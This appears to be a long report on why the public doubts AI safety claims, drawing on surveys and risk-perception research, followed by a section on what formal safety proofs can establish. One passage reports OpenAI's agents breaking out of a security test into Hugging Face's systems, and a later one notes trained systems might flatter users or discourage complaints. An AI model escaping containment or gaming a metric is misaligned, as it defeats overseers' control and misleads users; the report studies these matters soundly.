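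We learn little from either result about university researchers, who might be the most obvious independent experts. The best comparison is an old one, a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Respondents rated how much confidence they had in each of a list of actors to develop AI in the public's interest. University researchers came first, with 50% expressing a great deal or a fair amount of confidence, followed by the US military at 49%. Tech companies got 44%. Facebook came last, and more than four in ten respondents had no confidence in it at all.

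Zhang and Dafoe also asked about confidence in various groups to manage the development and use of AI, which is closer to judging whether it is safe. They found that 41% had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies and 26% in the federal government. Tech companies have probably lost that lead, given the later results from Anthropic and Verasight, but the surveys' wording differs too much to measure the change. The 2018 survey predates ChatGPT and listed OpenAI as an example of a non-profit research organisation. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the full comparison, so it isn't known whether university researchers would still come first.

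AI researchers ranked these actors differently from the public. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They trusted scientific and international organisations most to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western tech companies and little in national militaries, Chinese tech companies or Facebook. They differed most from the public over the military, which Americans had ranked near the top. The researchers know scientific organisations from the inside, so their high rating of them may be well informed, but they were also rating their own colleagues.

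### Why people want rules from institutions they distrust

Large majorities want outside rules for AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. The Straits Times reported that most respondents to the September Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. But most Americans doubt that the government can do this well.

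Most people who want the government to regulate AI do not say they trust it to do so. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. At least 51% of respondents therefore wanted government involvement without saying they trusted the federal government to make those decisions. In the Veleonis survey, 58% of voters favoured more federal regulation and 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly, so at least 41% held both views.

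This is less contradictory than it sounds, because judging AI safety involves several jobs and people don't want one institution to do them all. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey that asked separately who should write the rules and who should test AI systems before release. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The CNBC and Generation Lab survey, which covered 1,088 young adults according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, asked who should set the rules. The table shows these answers beside those on trust and final authority. A dash means there is no published figure.

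| Question | Independent experts | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should test AI systems before release? (Gallup, 2025) | 72% | 48% | 37% (each company) |
| Who should write the rules? (Gallup, 2025) | – | 54% | 53% (jointly), 16% (each its own) |
| Who should set the rules? (CNBC and Generation Lab, ages 18–34, 2026) | 36% | 40% | – |
| Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? (Anthropic, 2025) | 43% | 20% (federal) | 15% |
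| Who should have the final say in safety disputes? (Verasight, 2026) | – | 49% | 15% |

People clearly prefer independent experts for testing AI. Young adults divide about evenly over whether the government or an independent expert body should set the rules. The four-point difference is within sampling error, which is about five points for a gap of this kind before any weighting. Only 8% of young adults wanted no regulation. About half of adults want the government to settle disputes, perhaps because it can stop a company from releasing an AI system.

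People can also want rules without much faith in whoever enforces them. A diner who thinks the local food inspector is mediocre may still prefer a town with inspections, because the risk of getting caught gives restaurants some reason to clean their kitchens. Several of the most popular AI policies require little trust in any one judge. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported making companies publish the results of safety tests, which would let rivals, journalists and academics look for mistakes. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, the most common choice was legal liability for harm, which 47% put in their top three. A court can hold a company liable for harm even if nobody judged the system correctly beforehand.

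### Does "independent" mean anyone in particular?

Quinnipiac's question didn't name any independent evaluators, so its 86% isn't clear evidence that people trust them. Verasight's question didn't name any either, and 89% supported review of the most powerful systems by "independent, third-party evaluators" before deployment. Respondents could imagine whichever evaluator they liked best, whether a university laboratory or a federal agency. The word "independent" is also appealing, since it is hard to think of a reason to prefer standards that aren't independent.

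The lack of a "not sure" option probably also raised support for third-party review in Verasight's poll. When Verasight offered the same people that option in a question about whom they trusted on the disputed model, most chose it. The missing option can't explain most of the support, since only about 5% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on independent standards. But the "not sure" answers suggest that many who want an outside judge would have difficulty choosing one.

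Support might well drop if pollsters named an organisation. In the 2018 survey, people had more confidence in "tech companies" to manage AI than in any of the particular tech companies listed. Verasight's survey also contains a small experiment on naming. It asked half the sample about a proposal by "a Senator" to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and 69% supported it. The other half learned that the senator was Bernie Sanders, and 64% supported it. Sampling error could produce a difference of about that size, and a senator isn't a safety evaluator. Still, it would be risky to assume that any real body would get the same 86% support.

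There is better evidence that people distrust self-certification, in which a company declares its own product safe. Verasight found that 43% of Americans think the regulations AI companies propose are mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% think they are mainly meant to protect the public. In the Gallup survey, only 16% would let each company write its own rules. Many people would still give companies a role. More than a third would have each company test its systems, and just over half would let companies write shared rules together.

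So support for independent standards mainly shows that people don't want companies to check their own work, and partly that they have some general goodwill towards experts. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trust independent experts, which is evidence of that goodwill, but about twice as many want independent standards. When choosing among measures, 29% of Anthropic's respondents put "independent watchdogs with real power" in their top three, fewer than chose putting safety before growth (44%) and far fewer than chose liability.

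A new evaluator would also have to win trust from both parties, which is harder than winning their support for safety rules. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. But Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (2026) found that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. An evaluator staffed by scientists would probably start with more trust among Democrats.

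## Why do people doubt experts who say AI is safe?

People might doubt a safety claim because they know too little about AI, because they suspect the speaker's motives, because bad news has already reduced their trust, or because other experts are telling them to worry. Someone can have all of these reasons at once, but it matters which is strongest because they call for different remedies. A better explanation of how engineers test AI would help people who lack knowledge, but would do little for people who think the speaker is protecting a share price. Researchers have hardly tested these explanations on claims about AI safety, and much of the evidence therefore comes from research on nuclear fallout, medicines and climate change.

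### Too little knowledge

In 2000 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, declared a "crisis of trust in science" after scandals over "mad cow disease" and the drug thalidomide, among others. Toreini and colleagues recount that the usual response was to try to teach the public more science. This assumed that people are sceptical because they are ignorant and that facts will correct them, a view sociologists call the deficit model. Under this model, people would believe claims that AI is safe if they understood the technology as well as experts do.

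The best-known case against the deficit model concerns sheep in Cumbria, in north-west England. The Chernobyl nuclear power plant in the Soviet Union exploded on 26 April 1986, and rain deposited some of its radioactive caesium on British hills. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, on 13 May the agriculture ministry found Cumbrian lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, 50% above the limit. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. Together with similar measures elsewhere, the restrictions affected about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the British flock. Some controls remained until 2012, according to the Food Standards Agency.

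Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* explains that the official advice rested on a false model of how caesium behaves in upland soil. Scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium, as clay does, but plants in peaty hill soil kept absorbing it and sheep kept eating the plants. The scientists also ignored the farmers' advice about a field experiment and fenced sheep into a plot, although you can learn little about sheep that roam a hillside by studying penned ones.

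In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne argued from the farmers' reactions that whether people accept scientific advice depends mainly on how much they trust the institutions giving it, and that this trust depends on their social relationships and identities. Wynne also wrote of "as if" trust, which Toreini and colleagues describe as an ambivalent kind of reliance. People know they can't avoid depending on experts, so they act as if they trusted them. The farmers, for example, had to obey the ban whatever they thought of the ministry.

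Times Higher Education's reviewer doubted that social identity adds much to this story. Perhaps the officials were simply wrong and the farmers noticed. Even then, the case is evidence against the deficit model, because the farmers knew more about the points that mattered. But if the reviewer is right, the scientists mostly needed to be correct, or less sure of themselves, rather than to have the better relationship with the farmers that Wynne's explanation calls for.

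The Cumbrian farmers knew their hills, but most people who doubt AI safety claims have no comparable knowledge of AI. A nurse may well see how a chatbot could fail on her ward, but people can't learn from everyday experience whether a company has trained a dangerous tendency out of a model. The Cumbrian case shows that public doubt can be well informed, but we can't conclude from it that doubt about AI safety is.

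A more direct test is to ask people who do know about AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two Pew surveys from 2024, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 AI experts living in the US. Pew drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the same study, gives further results.

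| Answer | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
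| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |

The first three rows are roughly what the deficit model predicts, with experts far more hopeful about AI and far less worried about jobs than the public. But more than half of experts doubt that companies will act responsibly, only four percentage points fewer than among the public.

Even that four-point gap between experts and the public may reflect which experts replied. Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers because there is no census of AI experts to weight them to. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. That 21-point gap is about five times the gap between experts and the public, so if more university researchers had answered, the experts might have looked more distrustful than the public. The survey can't show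 whether company experts are more trusting because they know reassuring things that outsiders don't, because they already trusted companies when they went to work for them, or because they are loyal to their employers.

Experts also disagree with one another in ways that knowledge doesn't obviously explain. Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of women. Experts are also sometimes more pessimistic than the public. For example, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

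The deficit model has some support. Palm and colleagues review several studies in which people who knew more about AI viewed it more favourably. Said and colleagues found that Germans with more knowledge of AI saw fewer risks and more benefits. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that American graduate students in computing and analytics were more positive about AI than the general public. But people who like AI are more likely to study it, so their enthusiasm could have come before their knowledge.

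Changes over time fit the model less well. Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though it changed the wording of the question in between. Concern didn't fall, as it should have if familiarity relieved people's worries. The share who were more concerned than excited was 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Younger adults use chatbots more, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, against 37% of those aged 50 and over. Using a chatbot doesn't teach anyone how it works, so these figures are stronger evidence against the idea that familiarity reduces concern than against the idea that knowledge does.

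Lack of knowledge probably explains a good part of why the public expects less from AI than experts do, but it explains very little of the doubt about AI companies. People have to trust a company to accept its claim that its AI is safe.

### Suspicion of motives

A company that profits when people think its product is safe will call the product safe whether or not it is, so listeners learn little from its statement, even if it is true. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, because a company can run ten honest tests and talk mostly about the eight that went well.

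*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012) tested how industry funding affects doctors' responses to medical research. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying how rigorous each trial was and who had paid for it. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had, even for the most rigorous trials.

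These readers were doctors, so their suspicion can't have come from an inability to understand a trial. It may still have been excessive, because a well-designed and honestly reported trial is good evidence whoever paid for it. If an AI company ran an excellent safety test, even people who know how to read the test might similarly trust the result less because the company ran it.

People also judge scientists by their employer. *Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023) reports an experiment from March 2020 with 1,005 American adults. Each respondent saw five pairs of invented scientists and chose one from each pair to advise local government. The scientists' sex, race, field and employer varied at random, so differences in the other traits can't explain a consistent preference for one employer. Changing a scientist's employer from the government to a university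 raised the chance of being chosen by 9 percentage points.

Respondents also rated each scientist on qualifications and on caring about the public's best interests. Industry scientists scored lower on caring about the public. Americans view AI scientists similarly. They rate them as fairly competent but lower on shared values and, as the prudence score shows, on unintended consequences.

The same experiment gives reasons not to put too much weight on motive. A scientist's field mattered more than their employer, with respondents favoring physicists, medical scientists and environmental scientists over economists by 16 to 31 points. Republicans preferred scientists from industry, while Democrats preferred those from universities, and the sample leaned Democratic. Half the respondents also saw each scientist's party, and for them the employer mattered less. So the claim that people distrust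 scientists who work for profit describes some Americans much better than others. Sonmez and colleagues also varied where scientists worked but not who funded them, so the many AI professors whose university laboratories run on AI companies' money don't fit neatly into their categories.

Non-specialists blame financial incentives for scientific disputes more than scientists do. Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, surveyed climate scientists, other experts, and students and graduates from two universities. One question asked how important various factors were in sustaining disagreements about climate change, from 0 (not important) to 4 (very important). Students and graduates each rated financial incentives 3.2 on average, while climate scientists rated them 2.1. Astrophysicists, asked about disputes over cosmic rays, rated financial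 incentives in their own field 1.2.

The non-specialists mainly suspected that money and political ideology influenced scientists. They rated the influence of attention-seeking at 1.8 and 2.0, close to the climate scientists' 1.7, so they weren't simply cynical about scientists. The climate scientists may have been too generous because they were judging their own colleagues, and the students and graduates don't represent the public. But there is far more money in AI than in cosmic rays, and people who expect money to bias climate science would presumably expect it to bias AI research too.

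Suspicion of commercial motives explains fairly well why Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted independent experts far more than AI companies, but it explains the overall level of trust less well. Respondents trusted the federal government only slightly more than the companies, although it doesn't sell AI products, and fewer than half said they trusted independent experts. Counting votes and research grants as suspect motives would give every group one, and motive would then no longer explain why people trust some groups more than others.

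### Bad news outweighs good

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In the supporting study, 103 students read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant in their community and rated how much each would change their trust in the plant's management. The bad news affected trust much more than the good news. The one piece of good news that strongly raised trust was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down.

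Slovic offered several reasons. Bad events are definite and make the news, while good safety performance usually means that nothing happens. People also tend to believe sources of bad news more than sources of good news. Distrust then reinforces itself, because people who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that might change their minds and interpret new events with suspicion.

This asymmetry can look like a bias, but a perfectly rational person would often show it too. Suppose that a careful AI company has a 1% chance of a serious incident in any year and a careless one has a 10% chance, and that someone thinks a certain company is equally likely to be either. (The numbers are invented.) If an incident happens, the odds that the company is careless become

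$$\frac{0.10}{0.01} = 10 \text{ to } 1,$$

which is a probability of 91%. If a year passes without an incident, the odds become $0.90/0.99$, or about 0.91 to 1, and the probability falls only from 50% to 48%. After one incident, it would take about 24 quiet years to get back to even odds. A failure in a system that someone had publicly called proven might do even more damage, because it would also cast doubt on the method.

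Later tests have complicated Slovic's claim. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon asked Britons about genetically modified food and found the same overall asymmetry. But people with firm views for or against such food mostly interpreted events to fit those views, and bad news carried extra weight mainly with people in the middle. Mathew White and Richard Eiser (2005) found that the size of the asymmetry depended on how specific the information was and how risky people thought the hazard was. Like Slovic's students, these respondents were mostly reacting to news on a questionnaire, and they may react differently to real events over several months.

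In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to about half in 2023, then stayed within a couple of points of that until June 2026. The share with little or no confidence in AI companies was the same in February 2026 as in 2024. If Slovic's asymmetry meant that trust could only fall, both shares should have kept rising, since AI produces bad news all the time. People may have settled into firm opinions that new events no longer shift much, as Poortinga and Pidgeon's results would suggest. Or good experiences with chatbots may have been offsetting the bad news.

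In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This closely matches the kind of bad news that Slovic's theory says damages trust, because it was definite, easy to picture and about control, which safety claims promise. The test was supposed to be contained, so the breakout also reflected on OpenAI's competence at safety work in particular. But it can't have caused most of the public's doubt about AI companies, because the Pew figures above were all collected earlier.

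It is hard to say whether the break-in added to that doubt. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of Americans who saw AI having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within sampling error. September's figure was also the highest since the question began in March, but that is weak evidence of a real increase. If the pollster asked every month, there were seven readings, and with no real change the latest would be the highest about one time in seven.

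Even if the rise was real, its timing doesn't suggest that the break-in caused it. OpenAI's incident report dates the attack to 11–13 July, so people who answered in August could already have heard about it. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on 26 August, which might have had a delayed effect, but around the same time an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, and AI companies called for a slowdown. The Straits Times also mentions uncertainty about jobs and neighbours' anger over noisy data centres in the run-up to the November midterm elections. Any of these could have changed the answers of three people in a hundred.

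The question was also about AI's effect on society, not trust in anyone. Only 11% called that effect positive, and the remaining half were unsure or didn't answer, so a small shift among undecided people could produce the whole change. To measure how the break-in affected trust, a pollster would need to interview the same people before and after it and compare those who had heard about it with those who hadn't. Showing the news to a random half of a sample would be cheaper, but by September it would have been hard to find many people who hadn't seen it.

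Slovic's argument is a good explanation of why trust would be slow to recover after an incident, but a much weaker explanation of why trust in AI companies was low in the first place.

### Warnings from the experts themselves

Some of the people building AI are telling the public to worry about it. In general, listeners give more weight to a speaker who argues against his own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed this in *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator* (1966). A convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more. People who suspect experts' motives apply the same reasoning in reverse. If someone has every reason to say that a product is safe but says it isn't, the most likely explanation is that he believes it.

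Admitting ignorance can help in a similar way. *The science of the lambs* (Collins and Pinch, 2014) quotes a farmers' union representative from the Cumbrian affair: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

By this standard, the researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September should carry a lot of weight. NDTV reported that he left before his equity in the company had vested, so speaking out seems to have cost him money. Evan Hubinger, who echoed the warning, still works at Anthropic, but his statement is unflattering to the company.

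Company leaders' warnings are more ambiguous. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sceptics can read such warnings as marketing, because a leader who says his technology could be catastrophic is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may please customers and investors. Strict rules can also favour a large company, which can more easily afford to comply than its smaller rivals can. Verasight's poll showed that many Americans already suspect AI companies of proposing rules for their own benefit.

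The idea that warnings about AI are marketing explains some warnings much better than others. It does little to explain why someone would give up his shares and leave, but it better explains a call for everyone to slow down together, because a company doesn't fall behind its rivals in a slowdown that binds them all, and loses nothing if the slowdown never happens. However, Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for others, which exposes it to embarrassing findings. A reasonable way to judge a warning is to ask what the speaker gave up by making it, though a sincere warning may require little sacrifice, and one that helps sales can still be true.

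In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight, and 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing, while 13% thought it would be bad. The companies didn't necessarily persuade them, since most of the people Pew surveyed in February, long before these calls, already thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Warnings can also change how people see the person who gives them. Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, showed 808 American adults a newspaper article by an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. Depending on the version, he warned about climate change, marijuana, flu or severe weather, without proposing any policy. Readers sometimes guessed his politics from the topic, and that guess could affect how credible they found him.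 Liberals adjusted their view of his politics most when he warned about marijuana, a worry more common among conservatives.

For now, AI researchers who issue warnings may escape this problem. The Straits Times reports that both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, have called for federal action on AI, so people can't yet tell which side someone is on from a warning about AI. If one party adopts the issue, half the audience could start to distrust a researcher who mentions a risk.

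A company's warnings about AI could make people trust its later assurances less or more. Suppose a company says that AI could be catastrophic, and two months later says that its new model is safe to use. Some listeners will think the company is contradicting itself or saying whatever suits it at the time. Others might trust the assurance more, because a company that has warned of danger before would presumably do so again if the new model were dangerous. Listeners learn little from an assurance by a company that calls everything safe. No experiment seems to have tested which reaction is more common with AI companies, although researchers could easily do so by showing all participants the same assurance and telling a random half about an earlier warning from the same company.

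A company can believe, without contradiction, that AI may become catastrophic in five years and that the model it is releasing today is safe. But listeners have to keep track of which system and which period each claim is about, and headlines rarely include those details.

Expert disagreement adds a further difficulty, because a non-specialist who hears one researcher predict disaster and another dismiss it can't check who is right. Beebe and colleagues found little sign that people write off climate science as a whole because its experts disagree. They asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that persistent disagreement may mean a field's methods aren't reliable enough. Students and graduates averaged 4.0, the neutral midpoint. Climate scientists rejected the idea, at 3.1, while the astrophysicists, who work in a field where good data are scarce, leaned towards accepting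 it for their own field, at 4.8.

AI researchers have no consensus about how dangerous future systems will be, so someone who hears them argue and does not believe a confident safety claim may have understood the state of the field quite well. This differs from climate science, where researchers agree about the main facts and anyone who exaggerates their disagreements is misleading the public.

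## What does a mathematical proof of AI safety establish?

A safety proof establishes a conditional statement. If certain assumptions about the world hold, then a mathematical model of the system satisfies a specification, which is the exact property that someone wanted to prove. With $A$ for the assumptions, $M$ for the model and $S$ for the specification, every safety proof has the form

$$A \Rightarrow (M \text{ satisfies } S).$$

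A correct mathematical proof of AI safety concerns a mathematical model of a system, not the system itself. Experiments therefore cannot refute the proof, and a system with such a proof can still hurt people.

### A car that provably stops

Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) takes 0.2 seconds to react to an obstacle and then brakes steadily at 8 m/s². It covers 20 × 0.2 = 4 metres before the brakes act. A car braking steadily at rate $a$ from speed $v$ travels a further $v^2/2a$, which here is 400/16 = 25 metres. The car therefore stops in 29 metres, which proves that it never hits a stationary obstacle that it detects 30 metres away.

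Now it rains, and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on the wet road. It needs 4 + 50 = 54 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at nearly 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. The theorem is still true, but it assumed that the car brakes at 8 m/s², and that assumption has failed.

The model can also differ from the car on the road. Suppose a software update adds a tenth of a second to the reaction time. Even on a dry road, the car now needs 31 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. The manufacturer's proof is still valid, but it describes the car as it was before the update. Nora Ammann (2026) treats this as an open problem in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme that she directs. People who didn't do the verification need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them.

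A specification can leave out a harm. A car that obeys the rule "Never hit a stationary obstacle" could still be hit from behind by a lorry that can't stop in 29 metres, or could hit a child who runs into the road. (A car that never moves would also satisfy the rule.) Intel and Mobileye's formula for self-driving cars also leaves out some harms, because it covers only the accidents that the car itself causes.

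Finally, the proof tool may be faulty. Proofs about real software are usually far too long to read, so people rely on a proof checker, a program that confirms each step. A bug in the checker could make it accept a false theorem. This is probably the smallest of the four worries, because a person can read all of a short checker but can't review everything that might happen on a road. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a general-purpose checker that is only 300 lines long, which a competent programmer can read in an afternoon. As AI produces more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specification and the assumptions, which humans will have to check carefully.

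### How likely are the assumptions to hold?

The braking proof needs at least four assumptions. The road is dry, the brakes are in good order, the camera picks up the obstacle at 30 metres, and the obstacle stays where it is. Suppose that each holds on 95% of occasions, independently of the others. (The figure is invented.) The chance that all four hold is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81.$$

So a flawless proof covers about four in five emergencies. In the rest, the car may still stop in time, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

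The assumptions probably aren't independent, since rain both wets the road and blurs the camera. That helps a little, because when failures coincide, all the assumptions hold more often. If four assumptions each hold 95% of the time, all four hold 80% of the time if their failures never coincide and 95% if they always do. The number of assumptions can matter more, since 20 independent ones that each hold 95% of the time all hold together only 36% of the time.

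A safety guarantee also weakens the longer a system runs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a model of the world that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A system proved safe for $n$ steps of the model will then be safe in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If the chance of error is one in 10,000 each second, an hour of driving gives $0.9999^{3600}$, or about 0.70. This is a lower limit, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but people who hear "proven safe" probably expect a stronger guarantee than 70%.

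### What people have proved about learned systems

The braking proof covers obstacles that the car detects, and a modern self-driving car detects them with a neural network. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up following, so there is no short list of them to reason about.

The most common kind of proof about neural networks concerns local robustness. It shows that small changes to one particular input can't change the network's answer. If $f$ is the network and $x_0$ is a photograph of a lorry, the specification is

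$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for each pixel } i, \quad f(x) = f(x_0).$$

A simple way to prove this is to run ranges of values through the network instead of single values. If each pixel can vary by 1%, the tool calculates how far the output of each neuron in the first layer can vary, then does the same for each later layer, up to the final scores. Suppose the score for "obstacle" must lie between 2.1 and 3.0 and the score for "clear road" between 0.4 and 1.6. The ranges don't overlap, so no such change can make the network miss the lorry.

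The ranges often overlap, because they widen from layer to layer and include combinations that can't occur. The tool then has to split the problem into cases. In a common design, each neuron is either active or inactive, so 300 neurons allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Good tools rule out nearly all of these without examining them one by one, but the computing time still tends to rise steeply with the network's size.

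A local robustness proof also covers only one photograph and its near-copies. A tool could repeat the proof for 10,000 photographs without proving anything about a photograph of another lorry, or of the same lorry in fog, because fog changes most pixels by far more than 1%.

People can prove more about small controllers, because these may have only a handful of inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. They could prove statements about whole regions of flight, for example that a network never outputs "no conflict" when another aircraft is at a certain range, straight ahead and approaching.

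For controllers that run continuously, engineers can look for a certificate. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the system a number that falls as the system runs and is lowest at the desired state, like the height of a marble settling in a bowl. If such a function exists, the system settles down. Many systems are too complicated for people to write one by hand, but Ammann describes training a neural network to act as the certificate. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding it, so nobody has to trust the method that found it. Even so, she writes that it may not be tractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable.

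There seems to be no agreed record for the largest network verified by 2025 or 2026. By 2022, tools in an annual verification competition were already being run on image classifiers with over 100 million parameters, but only to check local robustness, meaning whether a tiny change to one input alters the answer. Some language models have around a trillion parameters, and people want to know much more about them than that. No published proof appears to cover the general behaviour of a large language model.

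Researchers have also tried to replace the network with code after training. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool analysed the network and wrote Python code that does the same thing, and the researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition has a short, exact definition, and it isn't clear that anyone could describe how a network recognises lorries nearly as briefly.

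The most practical approach so far is to leave the model unverified and prove something about the software around it. In a car driven by a neural network, a small program could compare the stopping distance with the clear road ahead and brake whenever the margin gets too thin, whatever the network outputs. The proof then covers only that program. A spending limit on a mill's AI purchasing agent works the same way.

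Much of the progress in scaling up proofs has been in ordinary software of this kind. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components, such as the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries suggest that AI is making such work much faster. But none of these proofs is about how an AI model will behave.

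### What undecidability does and does not rule out

Some people think that proofs of AI safety are impossible in principle, because of results in the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

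The argument can be illustrated with self-driving cars. Suppose a perfect checker could correctly determine whether any driving program is safe. A programmer could then write a driving program that runs the checker on its own code. If the result is "unsafe", the program drives carefully, and if the result is "safe", it crashes the car. Either way the checker is wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist.

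This rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't stop anyone from verifying a particular one. The braking proof above took only a little school physics. A useful checker can also return "don't know", and a regulator could treat that as a no. The regulator would then reject some safe programs, which may be acceptable. In the discussion under Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argued that nobody needs to verify software in general, because engineers can design particular systems with verification in mind. Bridge builders do something similar when they choose structures they know how to analyse.

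Nobody designed large neural networks to be easy to verify, but that doesn't make verifying them undecidable. A network that takes a picture of fixed size and performs a fixed number of operations has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could in principle try them all. In practice it couldn't finish, because a million pixels with 256 shades each allow $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ pictures. Turing's undecidability result is more relevant to an AI agent that runs indefinitely, stores notes and writes new programs for itself.

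*On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if someone could build a safe advanced system, nobody could prove that it was safe. It supports this claim with expert opinion. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, for instance, doubts that such a proof is feasible, and notes that the next revision of physics might make it irrelevant. He may be right, but he is making an informed guess about how hard the proofs would be and pointing out that an assumption about physics could fail. Neither point proves that a safety proof is impossible.

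### Why "be aligned" is harder to specify than "stop within 30 metres"

The specification "stop within 30 metres" compares two distances. If $x(t)$ is how far the car has travelled, in metres, since it detected the obstacle, the specification requires $x(t) < 30$ at every time $t$. Anyone can check whether the car complied by measuring how far it travelled.

An aligned AI is roughly one that pursues what its developers or users intend, and nobody has a way to measure intentions. People often haven't decided what they want in situations they haven't imagined, and a developer and a user may want different things.

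Even a narrower requirement is hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how one would formalise the rule that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. Advice to leave a steady job, for example, might help one person and harm another. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

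Developers can replace harm in a specification with something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but the measure may become unreliable when they train a system hard to minimise it. Complaints and harm probably go together in ordinary use, but the trained system may flatter people or discourage them from complaining. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A loose specification may therefore be dangerous for a strong system even if it is good enough for a weak one.

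A commenter under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, who strongly favours code that carries its own proofs, argues that proving a program resists attack is hard but feasible, because the proof mostly has to describe that program. Proving that the program never harms anything else is harder, the commenter argues, because a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. The proof would have to cover every such server to rule this out.

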